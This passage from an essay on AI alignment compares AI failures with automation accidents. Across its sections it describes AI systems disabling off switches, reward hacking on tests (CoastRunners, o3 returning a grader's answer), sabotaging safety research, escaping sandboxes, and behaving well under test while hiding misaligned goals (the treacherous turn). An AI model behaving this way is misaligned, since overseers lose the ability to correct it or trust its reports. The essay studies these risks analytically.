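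| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | How often she must be right for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | More than 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | More than 90% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | More than 98% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | Waiting is never better |

The last row matches a result in the paper. A robot that is certain of what people want has no reason to keep its off switch, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that machines should be uncertain about their objectives, but only up to a point, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. They also show that extra uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

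"The Off-Switch Game" accepts that some people should not have an off switch. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child one, because the car's task is clear and the child would not understand a fault. But a machine could apply the same reasoning to adults. Bainbridge had argued that a person checking a faster and better-informed computer has an impossible task. In the game, such a person has a low q, which lets mistakes through and also gives the machine a reason to bypass her.

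The paper models the overseer as making mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which is more favorable to her than my constant q.

The chance that the human allows an action worth U to her is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures her irrationality. With β at 5, she allows an action worth +1 only 55 per cent of the time, but allows one worth −20 only 2 per cent of the time. She therefore errs less when more is at stake, whereas the 737 MAX pilots were least able to judge what was happening when the stakes were highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors unrealistic and solves the game for arbitrary ones. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

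Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation. In the game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the overseer's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

### The Flash Crash and failures that spread

The best-known automation accident in the alignment literature is the stock market "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of machines far more intelligent than people.

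In his account, a large investor started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell futures contracts, which are agreements based on the later value of a share index. The program used trading volume to measure liquidity, or how many willing buyers the market had, and sold faster when volume was higher. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster.

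As an invented example, suppose the program sells 10 contracts for every 100 traded in the previous minute, and the other programs trade each contract it sells about 15 times. If it sells 100 contracts, 1,500 trades follow, so it sells 150 in the next minute and 225 in the minute after that. If each contract changed hands only five times, sales would halve every minute. Sales in such a loop grow when the selling rate multiplied by the number of trades per contract is more than 1, and nobody who designed only one of the programs could have worked out whether it would be.

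At 2:45 p.m. an automatic circuit breaker stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. By then some shares had sold for one cent and others for $100,000. The causes of the crash are less settled than short accounts suggest, and other explanations include deliberate market manipulation.

Bostrom draws three lessons from the Flash Crash: simple parts can interact in complicated ways, a program will keep following a sensible instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, and safety measures sometimes have to be automatic because people are too slow. But he calls the story a digression. The programs were not very intelligent, and he considers the threat they posed "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence. People who cite the crash as a small version of an AI catastrophe are therefore claiming more than he did.

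His second lesson can illustrate either a wrong purpose or a wrong model of the situation. The program had accurate figures but a bad objective if its task was to sell in proportion to volume. If its task was instead to sell in proportion to liquidity, the objective was reasonable, but the program relied on volume, which was a poor measure of liquidity. The third lesson is harder to apply to AI. The circuit breaker worked because the exchange had foreseen this kind of danger and because none of the programs was acting to keep the market open.

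Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined an accident of this kind on a much larger scale. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways society could lose control of AI. In one, machines become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Police forces, for example, might reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Society loses control gradually, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

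In the other, training produces some systems that seek influence. They would score well in training, because doing what people reward is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how common they would be. He thought influence-seeking was more likely because many different goals could lead to it, but that training, which changes systems gradually, might instil roughly the right behaviour first.

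In Christiano's scenario, the catastrophe would probably begin with a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, making the disturbance worse and pushing other systems into conditions they were not trained for. The result would be a "rapidly cascading series of automation failures". From the outside, it might look like any other breakdown of a complex system. Christiano says the key difference from "normal accidents" is that capable influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably could not remove them.

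Christiano's scenario combines two causes of failure. Some systems fail because conditions have changed and their model of the situation is wrong, and engineers could in principle repair or replace them. Others resist correction, and stop cooperating because people can no longer stop them. The Flash Crash is evidence only for the first cause, since the exchanges canceled the absurd trades that evening. Christiano gives reasoning for the second but no example.

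### How "accident" came to include a bad objective

In June 2016, three years before that essay, Christiano and five co-authors used the language of accidents for a more practical purpose in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They define accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour that can result from designing an AI system badly, and note that such accidents happen in almost any engineering discipline. They also argue that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative.

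OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which announced the paper, describes preventing accidents as "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do", which is close to a definition of alignment. The word "accident" now covered both a crash caused by a faulty sensor and a machine competently pursuing the wrong goal. Other writers later disputed this usage.

Amodei and colleagues sort the problems by where the design went wrong and illustrate them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Most of their examples fit the types of failure used in this history.

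| What the cleaning robot does | Their name for the problem | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | Negative side effects | Wrong purpose |
| Closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | Reward hacking | Wrong purpose |
| Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out methods | Unsafe exploration | Wrong model of the situation |
| Uses habits from the office on a dangerous factory floor | Distributional shift | Wrong model of the situation |
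| Hides from people so that they cannot point out new messes | Reward hacking | Resistance to correction |

A fifth problem, scalable oversight, concerns objectives that are impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, for example, but it cannot ask about every object. None of the five is about an operator who misunderstands the machine, which was the central problem in glass cockpits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the definitions against real cases and looks for what such frameworks miss.

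The robot that hides is easy to overlook in a list of tricks for scoring well, but hiding works only by keeping people from correcting it. Amodei and colleagues raise the same possibility when they propose "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a cheating system. They warn that a capable enough system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also argues that reward hacking has causes beyond careless design. A cleaning robot can observe an office only through imperfect sensors, so its designers have to reward it for what it sees. A measure that normally tracks success can also stop doing so once a machine tries hard to maximize it. The amount of bleach a robot uses may be a good guide to how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. The paper says that developers could often find and correct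 such faults in the simple systems of the time without much harm.

### From a boat on fire to cheating on tests

A program that played a boat-racing game became the standard illustration later that year. Researchers at OpenAI had trained it to play *CoastRunners*, which awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress towards the finish. They assumed a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

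The boat is a simple case of a wrong purpose, because better information about the course would only have helped it circle more efficiently. The example does not show a loss of control, since the researchers could see what was happening and change the reward, and the program's behaviour did not depend on whether they would.

Later measurements concern language models doing work that people might want done. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on o3, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. It found reward hacking in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the gap arose partly because the model could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. In one of them, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the answer the grader had already calculated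 and returned that.

METR also asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no all ten times. These answers count against the explanation that o3 cheated because it could not tell what people meant, and they fit Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding a wish and caring about it. They do not prove that o3 was using its knowledge of what the user wanted while it worked.

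In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment that connects reward hacking with resistance to correction. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, they asked it to work on code for safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking. In 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage the work. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared.

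The researchers had taught the model how to cheat, so the 12 per cent figure does not show how often ordinary models would do this. The effect of the instructions is more informative, because the same cheating led to different behaviour elsewhere depending on whether the model had learned it as forbidden or allowed. By contrast, a thermostat's or an autopilot's response to one setting does not depend on whether its makers approved of another.

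## The case that AI failures are ordinary automation problems

Samuel was the first to answer fears about learning machines by saying that they only do what people have put into them. Sceptics today usually combine three arguments, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. Some point out that engineers have made every dangerous technology safer by testing it and correcting its failures. Some deny that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be stupid enough to follow orders literally. Others, mostly from system safety, argue that failures come from whole systems of people, firms and machines, so it is a mistake to look for the fault inside the AI.

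### Trial, error and jet aircraft

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker uses Norbert Wiener's theory of feedback to argue against Wiener's own warnings. Wiener had treated laws, customs and institutions as feedback that lets a society correct itself. Pinker argues that accident statistics work the same way. Governments and engineers used them to change designs and write regulations, and rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker complains that people who fear AI write as if none of this had happened and engineers will suddenly hand the physical world over to untested machines.

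Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, prefers to compare AI to jets. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he imagines someone in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet and filling it with a thousand passengers without a test flight. He says nobody would do that, and nobody will switch on a superintelligent machine without testing it first. Anyone can imagine ways for an engine to explode, but decades of careful engineering that most people could not follow made airliners safe.

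The magazine's editors added a note that this trial and error had cost thousands of passengers their lives. Those crashes were part of how engineers learned. For trial and error to work, somebody has to notice a failure and trace its cause, and enough people and institutions have to survive it to build the next version. A plane crash meets these conditions because it is hard to miss, leaves wreckage to examine, and leaves the rest of the industry intact.

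Suppose engineers have to learn from 200 failures (an invented number) before a technology is safe, and each failure has a small, independent chance c of being unrecoverable. The chance of getting through all 200 is (1 − c)²⁰⁰. If engineers notice only half the failures, they have to get through 400 to learn the same amount.

| Chance that a failure is irrecoverable | Chance of reaching safety if people notice every failure | Chance if they notice half |
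|---|---|---|
| Zero, as with jets | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 2% |

LeCun accepts that his argument depends on AI's mistakes staying small. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects "iterative refinement", with mistakes that may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". He may well be right, but the history of aviation is not evidence for this, because no airliner could have wiped out humanity, however badly it was built. He needs a separate reason to think that AI's mistakes will stay small.

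The best reason to treat AI failures as ordinary automation problems is that small failures usually come before large ones and teach engineers how to prevent them. For example, Pinker wrote in 2018 that self-driving cars were not ready for city streets, and that same year one killed a pedestrian in Arizona. By November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) could describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Developers made them safer partly by learning from failures on the road, which took years because they could not risk many failures at once.

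People learn less from small failures when they can't tell what caused them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use social media to illustrate this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as normal technology. When a car hurts someone, people can fairly easily connect the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done, so companies have had less reason to correct them and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They largely accept the argument from jets, but this difference seriously limits it.

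LeCun also proposes hard-wiring certain objectives into an AI system so that it could not produce an output that violated them. He thinks writing these guardrails is less difficult than people suppose, because it resembles writing laws for people. But lawmakers constantly amend laws because people find ways round them, and Norbert Wiener's doubt about fail-safe devices applies here too, since a guardrail protects only against dangers that its author has recognised.

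### Whether a clever machine could be so stupid

Pinker also rejects monkey's-paw stories, in which an AI follows an instruction literally with disastrous results, such as flooding a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains but unable to understand a simple request. He insists that interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, adds that only in a television comedy would a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it.

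The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, likewise blames these fears on "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". In a later public debate, she criticized a scenario in which an AI asked to fix climate change decides to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. According to *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, she called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than people in all respects and still not understand why they had made the request.

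Mitchell takes the problem of interpreting requests seriously. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* opens with her memory of an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When something she typed produced an error, she could type DWIM and the machine would guess what she had been trying to do. It was right surprisingly often. She describes AI alignment as a larger version of the same problem, and she objects to people who imagine a machine that has solved every problem except this one.

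The usual reply is Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding a wish and caring about it. A tax adviser who finds a loophole knows that the legislators did not mean to leave it. Understanding their intentions may even help the adviser find it, because it shows what they overlooked. A capable AI could likewise exploit a loophole it knows is unintended, as o3 may have done when it cheated on METR's tasks.

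Pinker dismisses the fear of power-hungry robots by arguing that intelligence is the ability to reach a goal and that the goals come from elsewhere: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." This is a good argument against assuming that clever machines will want to dominate people, but it counts equally against his own assumption that they will want to do what people mean. Torres, a writer on existential risk quoted in *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, accused him of attacking straw men on this subject. The charge is fair for the dam example, since few people who worry about misalignment now think that the machine would flood the town through a misunderstanding.

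Mitchell's position is more consistent because she doubts that intelligence and goals can be separated. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. Mitchell, quoted in *What does it mean to align AI with human values*, objects that people who rely on the thesis imagine a superintelligence that is "oddly mechanical", with no goals or values of its own, waiting for humans to insert some. She and Pinker therefore reach the same conclusion from opposing premises. Her account of intelligence may be the better one, but it is not obviously reassuring, because if very intelligent machines must have values of their own, people still need a reason to expect those values to be good.

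Both sceptics have a point about misunderstanding, and stories in which a machine causes disaster by misreading its instructions now seem less plausible than they once did. The remaining concern is a machine that understands the request and does something else. Whether people would catch this depends on Pinker's other premise, that they would test the machine first.

### Failures of whole systems

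System safety explains accidents by examining how control over the whole system broke down. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies to AI seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson, the field's best-known theorist. The first is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". For example, a valve that opens every time it receives the command will still flood a factory if the command is wrong, while a sensor that often breaks may do no harm if the factory shuts down whenever the sensor fails.

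Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. A designer's job is to keep the system out of such states, using rules, physical barriers, training or law. Calculating the probability of an accident does not replace this work. In her account, whoever or whatever controls a process needs four things, which can be compared with the types of failure used in this history.

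| What a controller needs | Example of its absence | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that includes the safety limits | The bottle factory runs at full output with no limit on unsold stock | Wrong purpose |
| The ability to act on the process | The Ethiopian Airlines crew could not turn the trim wheel | None of the four |
| Feedback about the state of the process | A faulty sensor reports that the nose is too high | Wrong model of the situation |
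| A model of the process and, for a human controller, of the automation | Pilots do not know which mode the autopilot is in | Wrong model of the situation, or operator's wrong model of the machine |

The second row is an advantage of Leveson's scheme, but the scheme has no separate category for resistance to correction. A machine that falsified its display and one with a broken display would both deprive their supervisors of feedback, so the scheme treats them alike, although they would need different repairs.

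The sceptics' best historical evidence comes from Leveson, who wrote in 2012 that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The programs did what their specifications said, but the specifications were incomplete or wrong. If she is right, software usually causes accidents by correctly carrying out the wrong instructions, so this kind of failure is neither speculative nor peculiar to AI.

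Dobbe's example from government is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used an automated system to classify people by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Some families lost their homes. A more accurate classifier would have reduced the number of false accusations, but Dobbe thinks the designers had overlooked something more basic, the effect of an accusation on a family. If they had considered it, they would have seen that families needed a way to contest the system's decisions before being harmed by them.

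Dobbe still calls large language models "unsafe by design", because they are so complex and flexible that developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. He also warns that it is naive to think system safety methods can simply be applied to AI, and suggests that their main use may be to show when people should not use AI at all. In 2025 he responded to the first International AI Safety Report by complaining that AI safety was stuck in technical terms. Dobbe's position shows that someone can regard AI failures as ordinary and still be alarmed by them, unlike LeCun and Pinker, the best-known sceptics.

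### The crashes at Williston and Tempe

In their 2020 workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe applied the vocabulary of alignment to two fatal crashes. They began with safe exploration, which means learning without doing harm in the process. Tesla collected data from its customers' cars, and Uber hired people to sit in test vehicles. Raji and Dobbe argue that in both cases the public was taking part in a trial of products that were expected to fail, so the important question was what would happen when they did.

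On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing the highway, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. The car did not recognise the danger, and it did not slow down, sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. Raji and Dobbe connect the case with *safe interruptibility*, since the car would not stop unless its driver overrode it, which he could have done at any time but did not.

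The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accepted that both drivers had made errors, but it also found that Tesla's design had let the Tesla driver rely too much on the automation. The car monitored his attention by how he handled the steering wheel, which was not an effective way to keep him engaged. Raji and Dobbe describe him as "bewildered and terrified" when the danger became clear, but the findings they quote are about a driver who had stopped paying attention long before, the kind of problem Bainbridge described.

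On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. This resembles what AI researchers call *absent supervision*. However, Uber's managers could supervise operators by reviewing their behaviour afterwards. The NTSB found that managers "rarely did so" and criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

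Raji and Dobbe present that culture as the official cause of the crash. Dobbe's later chapter more accurately reports that the NTSB named the operator's role as the probable cause. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the safety culture. This correction weakens the claim that investigators looked beyond the individual, but most of the lesson still holds, because Uber had put one person in the position that decades of research on automation had warned about.

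Raji and Dobbe conclude that the safety features worked and that people failed to engage with them. They are right about the people, but the cases are a poor test of the alignment terms, which refer to narrower problems. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who introduced safe interruptibility, wanted a learning machine that would not learn to prevent people from interrupting it. The absent-supervisor problem, which Jan Leike and colleagues set out in 2017, concerns a machine that behaves differently when nobody is watching. Nothing suggests that the Tesla resisted its driver's braking, or that the Uber car drove worse because its operator had looked away.

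Both terms therefore describe a failure that was absent at Williston and Tempe. The two cars failed to correctly identify what was on the road, and the people in them misjudged what the cars could do. The crashes show that a machine can be interruptible and still kill someone, so an off switch is not enough to make it safe. But they cannot show that a machine that resisted interruption would be the same kind of problem.

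The rest of the paper raises a difficulty that does apply to alignment, which is that a system can harm people while doing what its designers intended. Netflix published customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and was sued over privacy. The company's purpose was clear and the programs served it, but the people affected had no say in that purpose. Discussions of accidents tend to assume a well-meaning designer whose machine does something unintended, and a definition of misalignment that refers only to what developers or users intended will miss cases like this one.

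### Where "AI as Normal Technology" puts misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the most developed version of these arguments. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think doing so requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Normal technologies can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet among them. They accept that AI will probably become more and more capable, but they hope to stop capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe.

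They are sceptical of two popular ways to do this. One is to align the model and then trust its decisions. The other is to have a person approve everything it does, which either leads the person to approve actions without properly reviewing them or makes the system so slow that a less careful competitor wins. Most of the measures they prefer lie in between. Several come from system safety, such as fail-safes and circuit breakers like the one that paused trading in the Flash Crash. They also borrow the principle of *least privilege* from computer security, giving a system access only to what its task requires, and want actions to be reversible wherever possible.

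Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage most of this. They compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo had the most cautious reputation and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture they call notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. The sample is small, and the link between caution and success could have other causes, but what happened to Uber's unit after Tempe looks like the correction that Pinker describes.

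The essay's treatment of misalignment fits less well with system safety, the discipline it borrows from. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish accidents from misalignment, which they define as a system faithfully following a flawed design or command. But Leveson says software usually causes accidents in almost exactly this way, so most of the accidents that shaped system safety would count as misalignment under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues avoided this problem by calling both kinds of failure accidents, although their usage hides other differences.

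Narayanan and Kapoor treat accidents as a familiar problem for developers and regulators, but call catastrophic misalignment "speculative". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement today could settle whether a war will happen.

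This distinction is helpful, and it does not justify ignoring speculative risks, since astronomers were right to keep watching YR4. But the comparison has a weakness, because an asteroid follows the same path whether or not anyone observes it. If an AI system behaved well because it had detected a test, more testing would not reduce the uncertainty in the same way, and might give people unjustified confidence.

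Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero mainly because an over-literal system would fail early tests. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This argument improves on Pinker's version because it does not depend on a theory of intelligence. Even if an absurdly literal machine is possible, it would never be given more important work.

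Their own examples show how tests can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals that needed the warning before the doctor had acted, it missed two-thirds of cases. The developers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot apparently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, so they did not discover how strangely it behaved in long ones. People noticed both failures after release, and the products could be corrected. The paperclip argument, however, depends on tests catching the problem before the system has power.

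Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defenders' advantages to deal with AI systems that deceive their testers. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put several layers of protection between a model and anything it could damage. These are reasonable grounds for hope, but this part of the argument rests on a forecast about new methods rather than on the record of past technologies such as aviation, where engineers never had to ask whether an engine was deceiving its inspectors.

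### Replies and a revised position

Some replies to the essay address its appeal more than its reasoning. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the essay has significant flaws and attributes its popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. That wish may explain the essay's popularity, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is correct. Prospect magazine contrasted the essay with the views of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who described AI systems lying to their users, apparently knowingly, against both their instructions and the purpose of their training. If he is right, such cases count against the idea that AI systems only do what people tell them to do. They count less against Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accepted that leading models show some deception but disagreed about how hard it would be to manage.

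In October 2026, LeCun was asked about a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said that he had "zero concerns" and called the incidents "totally preventable". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

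A better sandbox might well have prevented these failures, but fixing the sandbox would not settle whether the agents tend to try to escape. LeCun also seems not to notice what his first remark implies. If the agents were doing exactly what OpenAI had asked, then what OpenAI asked for differed from what it wanted, since it presumably did not want them to break into another company. Norbert Wiener had warned about that difference, and Samuel overlooked it in his reply, as LeCun does.

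Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani restated the more careful position in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They now describe advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. They say that some of the AI industry's harshest critics belong in the first group with its chief executives, because both treat the growth of capabilities as the only thing that matters.

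Narayanan and Kapoor's view of alignment has changed less than their tone. They treat alignment as one part of a "broad portfolio of defenses" and want resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, to become central. This is partly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so safety cannot depend on every developer aligning its models well. That reasoning applies whether a dangerous model is misaligned or misused. In the 2025 essay, however, they had admitted that the two views of AI can require opposite policies. Making powerful models widely available prevents a few companies from controlling them and gives defenders better tools, but it would be a serious mistake if some of those models were likely to escape control.

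The clearest change is in how they treat *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. The 2025 essay described a gradual increase in automation as more likely than a sudden leap. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests to give early warning of recursive self-improvement. They point to a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on long, open-ended ones. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. They intend to repeat the trial as the models improve, and the results could lead them to revise part of the case for normal technology.

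## The case that misaligned AI is a new kind of problem

Most arguments that misaligned AI is a new kind of problem are about machines that would plan ways around people's attempts to correct them. None of the aviation cases showed this kind of resistance. A faulty autopilot may overpower its crew, but it does not plan around them. Two other arguments, about how developers train AI and whether people would get a second chance, would matter even if no machine resisted correction.

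### Contamination does not try to spread

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination from a melted reactor is hard to contain and clean up, but it "isn't trying to not get cleaned up". Carlsmith calls this kind of damage passive, like that from a plane crash. An AI system with a bad objective, however, might work out that people would stop it and try to prevent that.

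Carlsmith limits the worry to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or scientific research. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And that model is good enough to predict what would happen if they gained power, or if people tried to switch them off. AlphaGo plans its moves in the board game Go, but its model covers only the board.

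The rest of the reasoning resembles Russell's example of the robot fetching coffee, since power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith adds that a harmful system that doesn't seek power can do only as much damage as its existing powers allow, and it won't fight to keep them once people notice the harm. It is hard to see how people would fail to contain such a system before it threatened everyone.

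To show that a real system fits this description, researchers would need evidence that it has all three properties, that its objective conflicts with what people want, and that the prospect of being stopped affects its plans. Carlsmith did not claim to have such evidence in 2021. He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that AI would permanently disempower humanity in this way by 2070. A year later he had raised this to more than 10 per cent. He thought the problem was new in kind but would probably not end in disaster.

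Some of the best replies are in Carlsmith's own report. Developers could build specialists, such as a system that is excellent at cancer research but cannot hack or manipulate anyone. They could also give systems short-term objectives, which leave less reason for schemes that take years to succeed. And people already work safely with others who don't share their goals. If Carlsmith hires a contractor, he doesn't need the contractor to care about his money. He can keep the contractor away from the company bank account and rely on the law to deter theft. But a contractor who was a better hacker might get into the account without anyone knowing, so safeguards like these have to improve as the systems do.

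Companies also have strong reasons not to sell dangerous machines. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes had direct costs of about $20 billion, and he points out that people would mostly not fly if nobody could build reliable planes. These incentives are a good reason to expect that visibly misbehaving systems will not spread far, but they are less reassuring about a system that behaves well for as long as doing so helps it.

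### When good test results stop being reassuring

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes how the safety record of automation could mislead people. In the story, a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AI, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from years of data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Researchers then test a far more capable system in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out. It then starts pursuing its own goals at everyone's expense.

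A system with a bad objective does best by cooperating while it is weak and people can still shut it down, then dropping the pretence once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this change the *treacherous turn*. In his scenario, the researchers' rule that smarter systems are safer works for years because the early failures come from wrong models of the situation, which greater intelligence tends to correct. The rule fails when the remaining problem is a bad objective, which greater intelligence makes more dangerous.

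An invented example shows how much testing can still achieve. Suppose that developers initially give their system a 50 per cent chance of being sound and a 40 per cent chance of having an ordinary fault, which would show up in one test out of five. They give the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that it is misaligned and behaves perfectly whenever they test it. If the system passes n tests in a row, the three possibilities have the relative weights

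0.5 : 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ : 0.1.

| Tests passed in a row | Sound | Ordinary fault | Misaligned but well behaved in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 17.9% | 13.7% |
| 20 | 82.7% | 0.8% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

After twenty successful tests, the developers can almost rule out an ordinary fault, and they are right to feel more confident. But the chance of hidden misalignment has also gone up, and another 80 tests would barely change it. How worried they should be depends mostly on the 10 per cent they started with, which they cannot get from the tests.

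Bostrom also imagines a system that deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way and lets its makers shut it down. The engineers who examine it learn a false lesson and put more trust in its successor, which has similar goals. This possibility is a particular problem for the automation analogy. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could learn from wreckage that the aircraft had not arranged to mislead them.

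A treacherous turn can also begin without any deception. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might start by giving helpful answers and earning money, because it has no better method. When it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, it does that instead. The AI has the wrong purpose, as the bottle factory does, but it resists correction only if it hides its idea until nobody can stop it.

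The philosopher and law lecturer John Danaher thinks this argument may prove too much. His paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares it with a defence of belief in God. Atheists point to suffering that seems to serve no greater good, such as a deer burning unseen in a forest fire, and infer that it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reply that humans can't draw this conclusion, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. The treacherous turn blocks a similar inference, from an AI seeming safe to it being safe, because the AI could outwit its examiners. Danaher, who is sympathetic to concerns about AI, argues that this either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or gives people another reason to share it.

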